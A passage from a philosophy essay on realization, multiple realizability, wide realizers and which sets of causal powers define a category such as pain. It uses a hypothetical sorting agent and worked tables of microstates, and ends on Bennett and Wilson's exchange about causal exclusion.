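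### Polger and Shapiro's objections

Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, refuse to treat the flat and dimensioned accounts as descriptions of two kinds of realization. They liken that to accepting that China's "democracy" is just a different kind of democracy from the West's. They think Gillett is wrong about realization, and they begin by arguing that his view contradicts itself:

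1. Whatever has a realizer is a property instance, and at least one property instance has a realizer.
2. Some of the things that have realizers have several different ones.
3. No property instance has several different realizers.

The first two premises imply that some property instances have several different realizers, which the third denies. The third premise seems obvious to Polger and Shapiro because an instance happens only once. Ann's headache this morning, for example, cannot occur again in a different brain. They allow that the realizer of a single pain might change while the pain lasts, but this is not the kind of case that made multiple realization famous.

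Endicott (2010), in *Realization, Reductios, and Category Inclusion*, removes the contradiction by rejecting the first premise. He defines realization for properties and then extends it to instances, so an instance of hardness has a realizer when the stone's parts have properties that realize hardness. On this account, both properties and instances have realizers, but only properties need several. Endicott reports that Gillett also rejects the first premise, though for other reasons. Endicott's solution is convincing, and the agent's question is about properties anyway, since a realizer set contains the microstates of many different things.

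Polger and Shapiro would not put properties in the set. In their view, properties do not do anything, so a realizer must be a concrete physical thing that does what the role requires. A realizer of pain, for example, would be something like a brain. This use of "realizer" is reasonable, but an agent that wants to reduce pain must still distinguish between states of the brain, because the same brain may be in pain on Monday and free of pain on Tuesday.

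They also accuse Gillett of begging the question. He faults the flat view because its supporters must deny that the bonds and alignments of carbon atoms realize hardness. But on the flat view those properties are not candidates, because they lack the powers that define hardness. Aizawa and Gillett make the same complaint about Kim, who assumes the flat view in his argument against multiple realization. Both complaints seem fair. Everyone involved agrees that a diamond is hard because of how its atoms bond, so the example cannot settle whether that relation should be called "realization".

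Their objection to the phrase "in virtue of" is more damaging. Parts contribute to wholes in many ways. Grains of sand make up a pile, the kinetic energy of gas molecules contributes to the gas's temperature, and a lever and a screw work together in a corkscrew. Gillett's definition uses the same phrase for all of these, so saying that the atoms' properties realize the diamond's hardness only repeats that the hardness depends on them. Polger and Shapiro compare this to the old joke in which a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep.

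Aizawa answers part of this objection by pointing out that he and Gillett do not use one word for every kind of dependence. They reserve "realization" for properties. They use "constitution" for individuals, such as a cell and its organelles, and "implementation" for activities, such as the contraction of a muscle and the chemical events in it. But the mass of a sand pile and a corkscrew's ability to pull corks are both properties, and the definition still does not distinguish how the grains produce the mass from how the corkscrew's parts produce the ability.

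Endicott favours a part-whole theory but agrees with the objection. In *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization*, he also examines Gillett's 2007 definition, which avoids the phrase. On that version, the powers of the parts together "comprise" the powers of the whole when mechanisms involving the parts "implement" a mechanism of the whole. Gillett does not define "implement", and philosophers often use it to mean "realize", so the definition may be circular. Gillett responded that he was describing concepts scientists already use, and that these concepts come as an interconnected package. Endicott thinks this leaves the definition circular, with more concepts involved.

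Endicott's repair requires that, given certain background conditions, the parts' having their properties both necessitates and explains the whole's having its property. In his first version, the explanation has to be mechanistic. But mechanisms, as philosophers of science usually understand them, have cooperating parts that cannot trade places. Swapping two grains in a pile of sand doesn't change its mass, whereas swapping a nerve cell's ion-channel molecules with its neurotransmitter molecules would stop it from signalling. A diamond is not a mechanism in this sense, so Endicott prefers a more general version that allows other kinds of explanation by parts.

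An agent cannot apply "in virtue of" as a test until something more definite replaces it, as vector addition does for dipole moments. For pain, the agent would need to know how nerve cells' activities combine to make a creature withdraw its hand or cry out, and neither version of Gillett's definition provides a way to calculate that.

### One kind of eye or two?

According to Endicott, Gillett argued in 2003 that octopus and mammal eyes are the same realization of being an eye on the flat view, but different realizations on the dimensioned view. Gillett preferred the dimensioned view's conclusion. Both eyes have a lens, an iris and a retina, but they evolved separately. According to daviddarling.info's *octopus eye*, an octopus focuses by changing the distance between its lens and its retina, and its light-sensitive cells point towards the incoming light, while ours point away from it.

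These verdicts concern how many realizations there are. Neither gives any reason to say that an octopus lacks eyes. Other examples from the debate follow the same pattern:

| Pair | Do both belong to the category? | Realizations on the flat view | Realizations on the dimensioned view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octopus eye and mammal eye | yes | one | two |
| Steel corkscrew and aluminium corkscrew of the same design | yes | one | two |
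| Plain aluminium corkscrew and one with a yellow tinge | yes | one | one |
| Two men with normal colour vision but different red-cone pigments | yes | one | two |

Gillett uses the example of a yellow corkscrew to answer the charge that every difference in composition creates a new realization. A trace element in the metal absorbs some light but does not bond with the aluminium or change its structure. Since the element contributes nothing to pulling corks, it does not create a new realization.

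The pigments are Aizawa's main example. At one position in the protein, some men have the amino acid serine and others have alanine. The two versions are most sensitive to slightly different wavelengths. Men with either version can pass the Ishihara test, in which people identify numerals on coloured plates, so Aizawa counts both groups as having normal colour vision. The versions also differ in polarity, but he ignores this because it contributes nothing to normal colour vision. He adds that different realizations must be at the same scientific level. Otherwise a single pain would have one realization in nerve cells and another in the biochemistry of the same cells.

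The answers in the flat column follow Gillett's and Shapiro's applications of flat accounts, but the subset account does not require them. A subset theorist may call two microstates different realizers because they differ in powers outside the profile. Endicott remarks that counting realizations requires criteria for "same" and "different" in addition to an account of realization.

Weiskopf (2011), in *The functional unity of special science kinds*, compares two other kinds of eye to argue that different mechanisms can have much in common. In the compound eye of a horseshoe crab, strongly lit receptors dampen the signals of their neighbours through an almost random tangle of fibres. In a mammal's retina, orderly layers of cells do the same job with different chemical messengers. Both arrangements sharpen edges. On the standard theory, both also make the animal see Mach bands, illusory light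 or dark stripes next to a gradient of brightness. Weiskopf admits that this theory may be wrong about the stripes, but the two eyes would still share the dampening. Shapiro discussed the same mechanism earlier and drew the opposite lesson, that there may be only a few ways to build an eye. A person could agree with either and still count the crab's eye as an eye.

The accounts agree about membership because the subset rule and Gillett's definition both require a thing to have every power that defines the category. Gillett's definition adds that the thing must have those powers in virtue of powers its realizers contribute. If all the powers of large objects come from their parts, this addition excludes nothing. But if a stone had the powers of hardness for reasons unrelated to its atoms, its hardness would have no realizer among the atoms in Gillett's sense. The stone would still scratch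 glass, and an agent looking for hard things would have good reason to include it.

Counting realizers can affect membership indirectly, if it leads someone to change the category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa and Gillett distinguish two responses in scientific practice. Scientists may keep a category that has several realizers, or they may replace it with a sub-category for each realizer. If the agent split "eye" in this way, it would have to decide whether it had valued octopus eyes, mammal eyes or both, and it could not decide this from the number of realizers.

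### Core, total and wide realizers

The accounts discussed so far place the realizer inside the object that has the property. Robert Wilson's *Two Views of Realization* (2001) argues that for many properties this leaves out something essential. (He is the Wilson of Wilson and Craver, not Jessica Wilson.) Many physicalists assume that a realizer is sufficient for the property and that it consists entirely of the individual's internal physical states. Robert Wilson thinks that often no single candidate meets both conditions.

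He starts with Shoemaker's distinction between *core* and *total* realizers. A core realizer is a state of the part of a system that most obviously plays a crucial causal role. C-fibre stimulation is the usual core realizer of pain, but it causes the right behaviour only when other parts of the nervous system are active too. A total realizer is a state of the whole system that includes the core realizer and is sufficient for the property.

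For a blood pressure of 120/80, the core realizer might be a strong heart together with clogged arteries. The total realizer is a state of the whole circulatory system. It excludes the person's height and hair colour, which are not states of that system, and the oxygen in the room, which Wilson treats as a background condition for having a working circulatory system. Strictly speaking, he says, only the total realizer together with its background conditions is sufficient for that blood pressure.

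An agent should not build its realizer set from core realizers, because the C-fibres in Baysan's Petri dish would then qualify. The choice of core also depends partly on the observer, since Wilson says that which cause stands out as important varies with our questions and background information.

In the blood pressure example, the whole system lies inside the person, so Wilson calls the total realizer *entity-bounded*. A *wide* realizer is a total realizer that extends beyond the individual who has the property. His biological example is fitness, an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in its environment. Two physically identical organisms can differ in fitness because they live in different places.

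An invented case with moths shows what this does to a realizer set. Suppose that birds find moths more easily when their wings contrast with the bark they rest on, so that a moth's chance of surviving to breed is as follows:

| | Pale bark | Dark bark |
|---|---|---|
| Pale moth | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Dark moth | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Let the category be *having a 0.7 chance of surviving to breed*. If the agent may use only the moths' internal states, it has four possible sets: neither kind of moth, pale moths, dark moths, or both. All four are wrong. For example, the set of pale moths includes pale moths on dark bark, which will probably die, and leaves out dark moths on dark bark. The correct set is {(pale moth, pale bark), (dark moth, dark bark)}. Its members are states of a larger system made up of a moth and a tree.

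More generally, let *X* be the set of internal states and *E* the set of states of the surroundings. A wide realizer set is a set of pairs (*x*, *e*), with *x* from *X* and *e* from *E*. The agent can ignore the surroundings only if, for each *x*, the realizer set contains either every pair with that *x* or none of them. The moths fail this condition because the set includes a pale moth on one tree but not on the other.

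Shoemaker's conditional powers offer a way to attribute some of this to the moth alone. Every pale moth has the power to survive with a chance of 0.7 *if on pale bark*, even while it sits on dark bark. An agent that valued this conditional power could use a set of the moth's internal states, but an agent that wanted moths to survive would need to know where they were.

For some categories, even the core realizer extends beyond the individual. Wilson calls these cases *radically wide* and gives social actions as examples. A person who signs a piece of paper might be withdrawing money from a bank, committing a felony or casting a vote. The signing involves a pen and paper as well as a body, and which action it is depends on a banking, legal or electoral system.

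Someone who wants to keep realizers inside the individual could treat the bark and the bank as background conditions. Wilson replies that this makes realization far too easy. With a suitable choice of background in each case, the firing of one neuron could count as a total realizer of pain, of anxiety or of the belief that trees are green. He concludes that we cannot simply choose to limit realizers to the body, because the larger systems are as real as the bodily ones.

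His reply rules out unlimited backgrounds, but it gives no general way to find where a system ends. Physiologists have identified the circulatory system, and Wilson suggests that the system for fitness is the organism plus "something like its niche". An agent whose model contains only particles would find neither boundary marked in it. The agent could vary the surroundings, as in the moth table, and include whatever changes the verdict. But this test would include the oxygen that Wilson leaves in the background, since a person without air soon has no blood pressure.

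For sorting, including too much is safer than including too little. If the agent adds a distant rock to its description of the moth and the tree, it has more pairs to consider, but the same moths have a good chance of surviving. If it leaves out the tree, it misclassifies half the cases in the table. It could even replace *e* with the state of the whole world, as long as it also specifies which moth it is asking about. Otherwise, a world with a pale moth and a dark moth on the same tree would get two conflicting verdicts.

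## Which of an object's powers define a category?

The membership rule R(M) needs a power profile, whether the realizer set contains whole objects or objects with their surroundings, and the subset account does not supply one. An object has an enormous number of powers, and most selections of them don't matter to anyone. Towl's example is a coffee cup, which can leave a round impression in clay and can look ivory to people with normal eyesight. Nobody has a word for things that can do both. The agent needs some reason to base a category on one selection of powers rather than another.

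### Which sets the rule can produce

The six microstates from the earlier table show how much the account settles by itself. The powers they could have were pulling away from injury (*a*), crying out (*b*), learning to avoid the cause (*c*), sending current to an electrode (*d*) and taking up a tracer (*e*). Someone could propose any non-empty set of the six as the realizers of pain, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible proposals.

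The rule cannot produce most of these sets. A set is *closed* if it contains every microstate that has all the powers its members share. Any set the rule produces is closed. Its members all have the profile, so any microstate with all the powers they share also has the profile and is in the set. Conversely, the rule can produce any closed set if the agent uses the members' shared powers as the profile.

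The set {m1, m2} fails. Its members share *a* and *b*, but m3 and m6 have those powers too, so no profile can admit m1 and m2 without admitting m3 and m6. Fifteen of the 63 sets are closed:

| Powers that all members share | Closed set | Other profiles that give the same set |
|---|---|---|
| none | m1, m2, m3, m4, m5, m6 | |
| a | m1, m2, m3, m4, m6 | |
| b | m1, m2, m3, m5, m6 | |
| e | m4, m5, m6 | |
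| a, b | m1, m2, m3, m6 | |
| a, c | m1, m3, m4 | {c} |
| b, d | m2, m3, m5 | {d} |
| a, e | m4, m6 | |
| b, e | m5, m6 | |
| a, b, c | m1, m3 | {b, c} |
| a, b, d | m2, m3 | {a, d} |
| a, b, e | m6 | |
| a, c, e | m4 | {c, e} |
| b, d, e | m5 | {d, e} |
| a, b, c, d | m3 | {c, d}, {a, c, d}, {b, c, d} |

One of the fifteen is the trivial set of all six microstates. The account therefore rules out 48 proposals but gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining fifteen.

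Clear cases narrow the choice. Suppose again that m2 is the state of the burnt baby, and that m1 is the state of an adult with a burnt hand. Only four closed sets contain both, and their profiles are the empty one, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. If everyone also agrees that a creature in m5, which cries out but neither pulls away nor learns, is not in pain, only {a} and {a, b} remain. A creature in m4, which pulls away and learns but never cries out, is in pain if the profile is {a} but not if it is {a, b}.

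The agent could break the tie by putting every power that its clear cases share into the profile. This always selects a single set, the smallest closed set that contains the clear cases, and here the profile is {a, b}. But the result depends heavily on which cases the agent knows. If it knew only m2 and m3, the profile would be {a, b, d}, and the adult in m1 would not count as being in pain because nothing in m1 sends current to an electrode. An agent that had learned about pain only from humans would make the same mistake on a larger scale. Its examples would all share the powers of human nerves, so its profile would exclude octopuses.

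Even the 48 exclusions depend on listing only five powers. If a scanner lights a lamp only when it detects m1 or m2, these microstates share a sixth power, lighting the lamp, which the other four lack. Adding that power to the list makes {m1, m2} closed. If a scanner of this kind is physically possible for every set of microstates, the rule can produce all 63 sets. The account therefore excludes sets only if the powers allowed in a profile are restricted first.

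### Spurious kinds and restricted properties

Philosophers usually raise this problem as an objection to the claim that shared powers are enough for a shared property. Salt and sugar both dissolve in water, but in different ways. The charged ends of the water molecules pull salt's sodium and chlorine ions apart, while sugar molecules stay intact as they form hydrogen bonds with the water and separate from the crystal. A holly leaf and a glass bottle can both look green, but the leaf reflects green light and the bottle lets it through. Towl calls such groupings *spurious kinds*. Chemists may class salt and sugar as crystals, but they have no kind "salt-sugar" defined by dissolving, and he regards the shared power as a coincidence.

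Chemistry does without groupings such as salt-sugar, but it is less clear that they are bad categories for an agent. A cook who wants something that will dissolve in soup can use the category salt-sugar, but it won't serve someone sweetening tea. The two people have different goals, though each substance has the same powers in both cases. If a difference in mechanism were enough to make a kind spurious, corkscrew would be a spurious kind too, because the winged model and the waiter's model draw corks in different ways.

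Frugé (2021), in *Jessica M. Wilson. Metaphysical Emergence*, a review of Wilson's book, gives a systematic way to construct spurious properties. For any fundamental property P and any non-empty proper subset of its powers, there is a property of having *at least* those powers. A thing with this restricted property may also have P's other powers. The restricted property depends on P and has only some of P's powers, so it satisfies Wilson's schema for weak emergence, although it does not seem to emerge from anything.

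If the microstate m3 is treated as P, its four powers yield 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such properties. With twenty powers there would be more than a million. Restricted properties can also have many realizers. If several fundamental properties share some powers, having those powers is a further property, and each of the fundamental properties realizes it.

Frugé objects that a reductionist can accept all of this, so the schema does not separate reductive from non-reductive views. The agent has a different problem, which is that the construction treats pain, with the profile {a, b}, no differently from the other thirteen properties restricted from m3. Wilson could deny that those thirteen exist, but Frugé finds it hard to see on what grounds, since he defines them using only powers and sets, and objects do have them.

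Several philosophers have seen that something must hold a property's powers together. Frank Hofmann, who sketches a reductionist view of properties and powers in *Causal powers, realization, and mental causation*, concedes that it may face a serious "problem of the natural unity of properties". *Causal Nominalism* quotes Shoemaker rejecting the formula that a property "is a cluster of conditional powers", because he thought it sounded reductionist, although his own slogan that properties are causal powers might suggest that any bundle of powers makes a property. Shoemaker recalls in 2011 that he also held that properties with the same causal profile in a given world are identical. This guarantees at most one property for each profile but leaves open which sets of powers are profiles.

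Physical properties also have to be selected from among an object's powers, which gives the subset theorist some support. Towl imagines a property U that includes every power an object has at a given moment, so only exact duplicates share it. Having a certain mass involves only a few of U's powers, yet nobody calls mass spurious. Whatever justifies picking out mass might also justify picking out pain. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts physical properties but rejects mental ones. However, it doesn't specify which powers define an agent, because the obvious justification for picking out mass is that it appears in the laws of physics, and pain does not.

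### When is a disjunction a property?

Any realizer set can be written as a disjunction, such as "m1 or m2 or m3 or m6", so asking which sets define categories is much like asking which disjunctions are genuine properties. Kim pointed out that being an emerald is a genuine property even though it can be written as "being an African emerald or a non-African emerald". He thought disjunctions became a problem when their alternatives were too unlike one another.

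Shoemaker suggested that a multiply realizable property is "arguably identical" with the disjunction of its possible realizers, though McLaughlin notes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Shoemaker did not think every disjunction of properties is a property. In *Natural Properties and the Special Sciences*, Haug (2011) reports that Lenny Clapp also accepts that some disjunctions are natural properties. Haug draws on Shoemaker and Clapp when he identifies pain's powers with those that all its realizers share. If those shared powers are to define the disjunction, it must include everything that has them. This requirement excludes "m1 or m2" and allows "m1 or m2 or m3 or m6", as the closed sets did. But it also allows "m4 or m5 or m6", because those are exactly the microstates that take up a tracer.

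In 2001 Shoemaker added the condition that a set of powers corresponds to a property only if it contains every power that its members entail, either by the laws of nature or with metaphysical necessity. In the table, every microstate with *c* also has *a*. If the laws allow only these six microstates, *c* entails *a*, so {c} does not correspond to a property but {a, c} does.

The condition removes the nine profiles in the table's right-hand column. Each gives a realizer set that a remaining profile also gives, so all fifteen sets are still available. Haug reports that Shoemaker admits the condition is not sufficient, because it also allows "phony" properties made from arbitrary disjunctions.

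Haug also thinks the condition is too strong. Suppose that m3 were the only microstate in which a creature could pull away or cry out. Then *a* and *b* would entail *c* and *d*, and pain would have to include the power to send current to an electrode. Pain would have exactly the same powers as its realizer, so the two would be one property. Haug wants pain to be a distinct property even if it has only one possible realizer. An agent sorting microstates could use either profile, because both select m3. The profiles would select different microstates only if the agent later found one with *a* and *b* but not the other two.

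Wilson defends the distinctness of pain against an opponent who identifies pain with the disjunction of its physical realizers. She answers that an occurrence of a disjunctive type is an occurrence of one of its disjuncts. When a creature is in m2, the disjunction therefore occurs as m2, with the powers *a*, *b* and *d*. Pain has only *a* and *b* on that occasion, so it is not the occurrence of the disjunction.

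The answer is good if mental properties have fewer powers than their realizers. But it works just as well for the property of taking up a tracer, whose occurrences also have fewer powers than m4, m5 or m6. It shows how a category can differ from a list of its realizers, but it doesn't help us choose the category.

Wilson also considers critics who say that higher-level properties are only useful abstractions. She grants that her condition on powers does not rule this out, but argues that the critics must give a reason to distrust appearances. These include the distinctive classifications of special sciences such as biology and psychology, and the perceived unity of trees and tables. This may be a reasonable way to defend categories people already have, but an agent whose new model contains only microstates has lost those appearances along with the categories.

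These proposals about disjunctions all use only powers and the laws that determine which powers occur together, and none of them reduces the fifteen sets to one. Clapp observed that ideal scientists could in principle write physical predicates for what we now describe in mental terms, and that our own limits prevent us from doing it. The agent may not have those limits, but it could write out all fifteen disjunctions and still not know which of them was pain.

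### Powers that travel together

Towl suggests that the sciences look for powers that "travel together", so that the presence of one is good evidence of the others. If something looks spherical, it will probably leave a round impression in clay and roll down a slope. The powers need not always occur together, but the more reliably they do, the better the evidence that one property underlies them.

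This also uses how often powers occur together in some population. Suppose the world contains six creatures, one in each microstate. Five of the six pull away from injury, or about 83 per cent. Of the five that cry out, four pull away, or 80 per cent. Crying out is therefore very slight evidence against pulling away, so {a, b} is not a cluster.

Pulling away and learning are positively associated. All three creatures that learn also pull away, and three of the five that pull away learn, compared with half of the whole population. So {a, c} is a cluster, and so is {b, d}, with the same figures. No other pair of powers is positively associated. The profile {a, c} excludes the burnt baby in m2, and {b, d} excludes the adult in m1.

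The verdict changes if we add 94 stones, which have none of the five powers, even though the creatures stay the same. Only five things in a hundred then pull away from injury, but four of the five that cry out do, so crying out becomes excellent evidence of pulling away. If the agent requires each power in a pair to predict the other with at least 80 per cent reliability, {a, b} is the only pair that qualifies.

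The selected set of powers can change again if some of the creatures die. Without m2 and m6, the creatures that pull away are exactly the ones that learn, whereas only two of the three that cry out also pull away. The same standard now selects {a, c}, and the next burnt baby in m2 will not count as being in pain. An agent that wants to reduce pain should not be able to change what pain is by killing creatures. The agent could count possible creatures instead of actual ones, but it would then need to decide how much weight to give each possibility, and the powers do not determine those weights.

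Towl's better idea is to ask *why* the powers occur together. He is responding to Kim's worry about induction, which came from the discovery that jade is two minerals. Green samples of one mineral give little reason to expect the other to be green. Towl takes some counterexamples from Gene Witmer. Things people write after brainstorming, such as term papers and advertising copy, have little physically in common, but evidence from some of them can still support the claim that brainstorming improves the rest, because a common process produced the improvement. Towl adds that natural selection and the laws of aerodynamics give the wings of different birds similar powers, and that training can do the same for neural networks with different numbers of nodes and connections.

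A common process would make the category much more stable. If natural selection favoured creatures that both pull away and cry out, that explanation would still hold after the deaths of two creatures. The rule would also treat the earlier examples sensibly, since people design both winged and waiter's corkscrews to draw corks, whereas no shared history explains why salt and sugar both dissolve. The agent could use history only to choose the profile and still decide membership by powers, so a creature assembled by chance would count if it had all of pain's powers.

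One process usually produces many powers, which makes it hard to identify the ones that define a category. The evolution of nerves enabled animals to pull away from injury, but it also gave them tissue that sends current to an electrode. To exclude the second power, the agent has to say that selection favoured nerves *for* their effect on behaviour. Even that may not single out one set of powers. Haug mentions a popular theory that insect wings evolved from appendages that originally regulated temperature. A dragonfly's wing would then have two sets of powers, one for flying and one for controlling heat. Selection would explain both, so an agent would still have to know which of them it had valued.

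### Asking the sciences

Another reply is that scientists already decide which properties there are, and the subset account only has to describe the properties they find. Towl thinks this is broadly correct but points out a drawback. Kim and Fodor both held that science classifies things by their causal powers. If every subset of an object's powers is equally available, scientists must be using some further criterion to choose among them. Appearing in explanations cannot be the whole criterion, since phlogiston appeared in many explanations and did not exist.

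How serious this problem is depends on what the subset account was for. Wilson could accept a further criterion, because she does not tie the account to a theory of properties. But in *Subset Realization and Physical Identification*, Morris (2011) believes much of the motivation for the account disappears without an important connection between properties and powers. The agent only needs a profile, so it can side with Wilson.

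Haug gives the most developed version of this reply. Shoemaker required a set of powers to include every power its members entail, but Haug requires it to include only the entailed powers that are directly relevant to the aims of some scientific discipline. The profile of pain can therefore leave out the power to send current to an electrode if that power is irrelevant to psychology, even if every creature in pain has it.

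If psychologists care about *a*, *b* and *c* in the table, and only neurophysiologists care about *d* and *e*, psychology allows six of the fifteen sets. They come from the empty profile and from {a}, {b}, {a, c}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. Neurophysiology allows four, from the empty profile, {d}, {e} and {d, e}, and only the trivial set contains both the burnt adult and the burnt baby. So an agent that has reason to consult psychologists can discard most of the candidates. But the sets from {a, b} and {a, b, c} both remain, and only one of them includes the baby.

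The agent must also choose which discipline to consult, and nothing in the world seems to determine that choice. Haug argues that one physical property often realizes several properties that belong to different sciences. For example, the same complicated physical property of a flea realizes both being an insect, which matters to biologists who study ancestry, and being a parasite, which matters to those who study ecological relationships. Likewise, the brain state that realizes acute pain probably also realizes being highly vigilant and having certain kinds of neurons firing. These properties are different selections from the powers of one brain state, and Haug takes them to be equally real. Someone who wanted fewer parasites would make a serious mistake by consulting the biologists who study ancestry.

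### Natural joints

To deal with restricted properties, Frugé adds that only some properties "carve at the joints" of nature. Pain might do so, but the power to look ivory combined with the power to mark clay does not. Frugé acknowledges that this brings in "heavy metaphysical cannons", because the distinction is an addition to the theory of powers.

David Lewis took the distinction between natural and unnatural properties as basic and did not try to define it. According to *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience*, Shoemaker hoped to use causal powers to explain which properties are natural. A theorist who follows Shoemaker cannot then use naturalness to choose among sets of powers without arguing in a circle. Lewis avoids the circle, but only by assuming the ranking that the agent lacks.

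A single ranking of properties by naturalness, used for all purposes, would probably not favour the right categories. Charge and mass are better candidates for natural properties than pain is, and being a corkscrew is a very poor candidate. An agent that replaced "corkscrew" with the nearest natural property might collect levers instead of corkscrews.

Richard Boyd's account, which Haug adopts, makes naturalness relative to purposes. A property is natural for a discipline to the extent that referring to it helps the discipline fit its classifications to the causal structures it needs to track. Good classifications capture the causal similarities relevant to the discipline's goals and leave out irrelevant causal information. People's interests determine which structures matter, but they do not create the structures or fix where the boundaries lie. Parasitologists' interest in parasites, for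 example, does not determine whether fleas live on dogs.

Critics might object that this makes natural properties too easy to find, because anyone can invent something to explain and then declare the corresponding property natural. Haug replies that the explanations have to succeed, that a network of related aims must support the property, and that science seeks truths that are significant for understanding nature. These requirements would exclude the coffee cup's pair of powers. However, the last one relies on a view about what is worth understanding, and the agent's goal was for there to be less pain, not to understand nature.

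The agent could use its own goal, rather than a discipline's, to decide which powers define a category. This works well for corkscrews. Someone who wants corkscrews in order to open bottles can tell which powers belong in the profile, because the purpose is clear without a prior list of corkscrews. Pain is harder, because the agent does not want to reduce pain for some further purpose that would identify the relevant powers. To find out whether learning to avoid injury is relevant to its goal, the agent would have to know whether a creature that cannot learn can be in pain, which is the same disagreement as the one between {a, b} and {a, b, c}.

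## When do two different microstates have the same power?

The profile {a, b} admits both the burnt adult in m1 and the burnt baby in m2, but only because the letter *a* appears in both rows of the table. An adult who pulls a hand off a stove and a newborn who pulls its whole arm back make different movements with different nerves. If these are two powers, no profile containing the adult's power can admit the baby. Subset theorists have written a good deal about when two properties share a power, but mostly about two properties of one creature, because they were working on a different problem.

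### One reach with two causes

That problem is causal exclusion, which Kim pressed against philosophers who think that mental states depend on brain states without being identical with them. Suppose that Ann is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, sets out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true. Applied to Ann, they are:

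1. *Distinctness*: Ann's thirst is not identical with any state of her brain.
2. *Efficacy*: her thirst causes her to reach for the glass.
3. *Completeness*: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
4. *Exclusion*: if an event has several sufficient causes, and none of them causes another, they overdetermine it, as two children do when their rocks hit a window together.
5. *Nonoverdetermination*: mental causes do not routinely overdetermine their effects.

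Reaching is a physical movement, so Completeness implies that some state of Ann's brain is sufficient for it. Distinctness and Efficacy imply that her thirst is a second cause. It then follows from Exclusion that her reach is overdetermined. Ann's case is not special, so the same is true of every movement that a mental state causes, which contradicts Nonoverdetermination.

Bennett rejects Exclusion. Wilson in effect does too, but prefers to say that this kind of overdetermination is harmless. Wilson treats Ann's reach like her wince, in that the thirst and the brain state share one token power. Bennett compares this to two people who pay a bridge toll with one five-dollar bill from a piggybank they share, so that the toll is paid only once.

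Bennett then shows that this sharing has to be literal, so that the thirst and the brain state have *numerically* the same power, the way two sisters have the same mother, not the way they have the same haircut. It isn't enough for the thirst to have fewer powers than the brain state. A rock has fewer powers than an iPhone of the same size, but someone who throws both at a window can still overdetermine its breaking. It also isn't enough for each of the thirst's powers to be exactly like one of the brain state's. If Billy and Suzy stand five feet apart and throw exactly similar rocks at almost the same spot with the same force, their throws have matching powers and still overdetermine the result.

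### Tokens for exclusion, types for sorting

Microstates in a realizer set need to have the same type of power, in the sense that two people can have the same haircut. Two creatures never share a token power, so a profile of Ann's token powers would admit only her own microstate on that one occasion. The membership rule R(M) therefore has to compare types of power. But matching types doesn't solve the exclusion problem, since Billy's and Suzy's throws match almost perfectly in type and are still two separate events.

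An account that starts from types can do both jobs. Let the profile of pain be a set of types of power, and suppose that a creature's microstate has a token power of each type. We can then identify the token powers of that creature's pain with those tokens. Since the microstate already has them, inclusion of types guarantees inclusion of tokens. For example, the baby's pain has the baby's tokens of *a* and *b*, and Ann's pain has Ann's.

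Identifying the pain's token power to produce wincing with its realizer's is an extra assumption, because comparing types of power cannot rule out a dualist's claim that the pain has a second token power of its own. An agent sorting microstates can ignore this possibility if the dualist's pains accompany the same microstates that physicalists say realize pain.

Starting from tokens works less well. Wilson states her condition for a token feature on an occasion and then extends it to types. Pain as a type counts as weakly emergent if any pain ever has a proper subset of the token powers of the brain state it depends on, assuming that pain has no fundamentally new powers. This may be right about pain's status, but an agent who learns that Ann's pain met the condition this morning learns nothing about the newborn. To infer anything about the newborn from Ann's case, the agent has to know which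 similarities between their token powers matter, which amounts to knowing the types.

### Pebbles in a bucket

If the thirst's powers are literally some of the brain state's powers, then token powers must be things we can count and tell apart. Bennett finds it very hard not to imagine them as "pebbles in a bucket", and she regards this as a serious commitment. She doubts that Wilson can accept it while also insisting that talk of powers is only shorthand for what features contribute to their effects. Bennett says this is a challenge, not a refutation.

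She also has an alternative that does not mention powers. Two causes *c*₁ and *c*₂ overdetermine an effect *e*, she proposes, only if both of these conditionals are true:

- if *c*₁ had happened without *c*₂, *e* would still have happened;
- if *c*₂ had happened without *c*₁, *e* would still have happened.

Both conditionals must also be true non-vacuously, meaning that what follows each "if" has to be possible. Billy's and Suzy's throws meet this requirement, since either rock would have broken the window alone. In Ann's case, the first conditional meets it, since she would still have reached for the glass if she had been thirsty with a slightly different brain state. But if her brain state guarantees her thirst, it could not have occurred without the thirst, so the second conditional is true only vacuously. The two causes then don't overdetermine her reaching.

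Wilson (2024) replies in the same issue of *Argumenta*, in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, and first offers a counterexample. Suppose that Billy and Suzy agree that each will throw at a window only if the other does. Their throws plainly overdetermine the breaking, although if either had not thrown, neither would have. This does not seem to undermine Bennett's test, which concerns what would have happened if Billy had thrown and Suzy had not. Billy would have violated the agreement, but his throw would still have broken the window.

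Wilson's other objections are better. One is that the test may give different results for the same case in different conversations, because context determines which imaginary situation counts as closest to the actual one. Another is that the test depends on assumptions about necessity. Some philosophers who credit mental states with new, non-physical powers still hold that brain states necessitate them, for instance because they think that every law a property enters into is part of its essence. These philosophers can use Bennett's test exactly as a physicalist does. Conversely, a functionalist who thinks that the laws of nature could have been different may deny that Ann's brain state had to come with thirst, in which case both conditionals may be true.

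Wilson repeats that by powers she means only causal contributions, and she argues that even a follower of Hume can treat the thirst's contribution and the brain state's as one. A follower of Hume may notice that the regularities involving the two states overlap, with the same effect in the same circumstances, and may appeal to wider patterns of regularities to equate the contributions. She adds that the thirst and the brain state are two causes with overlapping contributions, and that she never held that the shared power is the real cause.

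The clarification makes Bennett's picture somewhat less strange. The Humean's method is less convincing, because Billy's and Suzy's throws also have a single effect. The wider patterns must distinguish their case from Ann's, but Wilson doesn't specify which ones do in her reply. As she describes it, the Humean starts out aiming to avoid overdetermination, which makes the identification look like a decision.

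Bennett's conditionals don't help an agent sort microstates, because the agent would already have to know which brain states guarantee thirst. Her complaint about counting powers matters more here, because it also applies to types of power. The rule R(M) depends on whether one set is included in another, so the sets must have definite members. If a power is just a contribution to some effect in some circumstances, the number of powers a microstate has depends on how finely one divides the effects and circumstances.

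### Constituted powers

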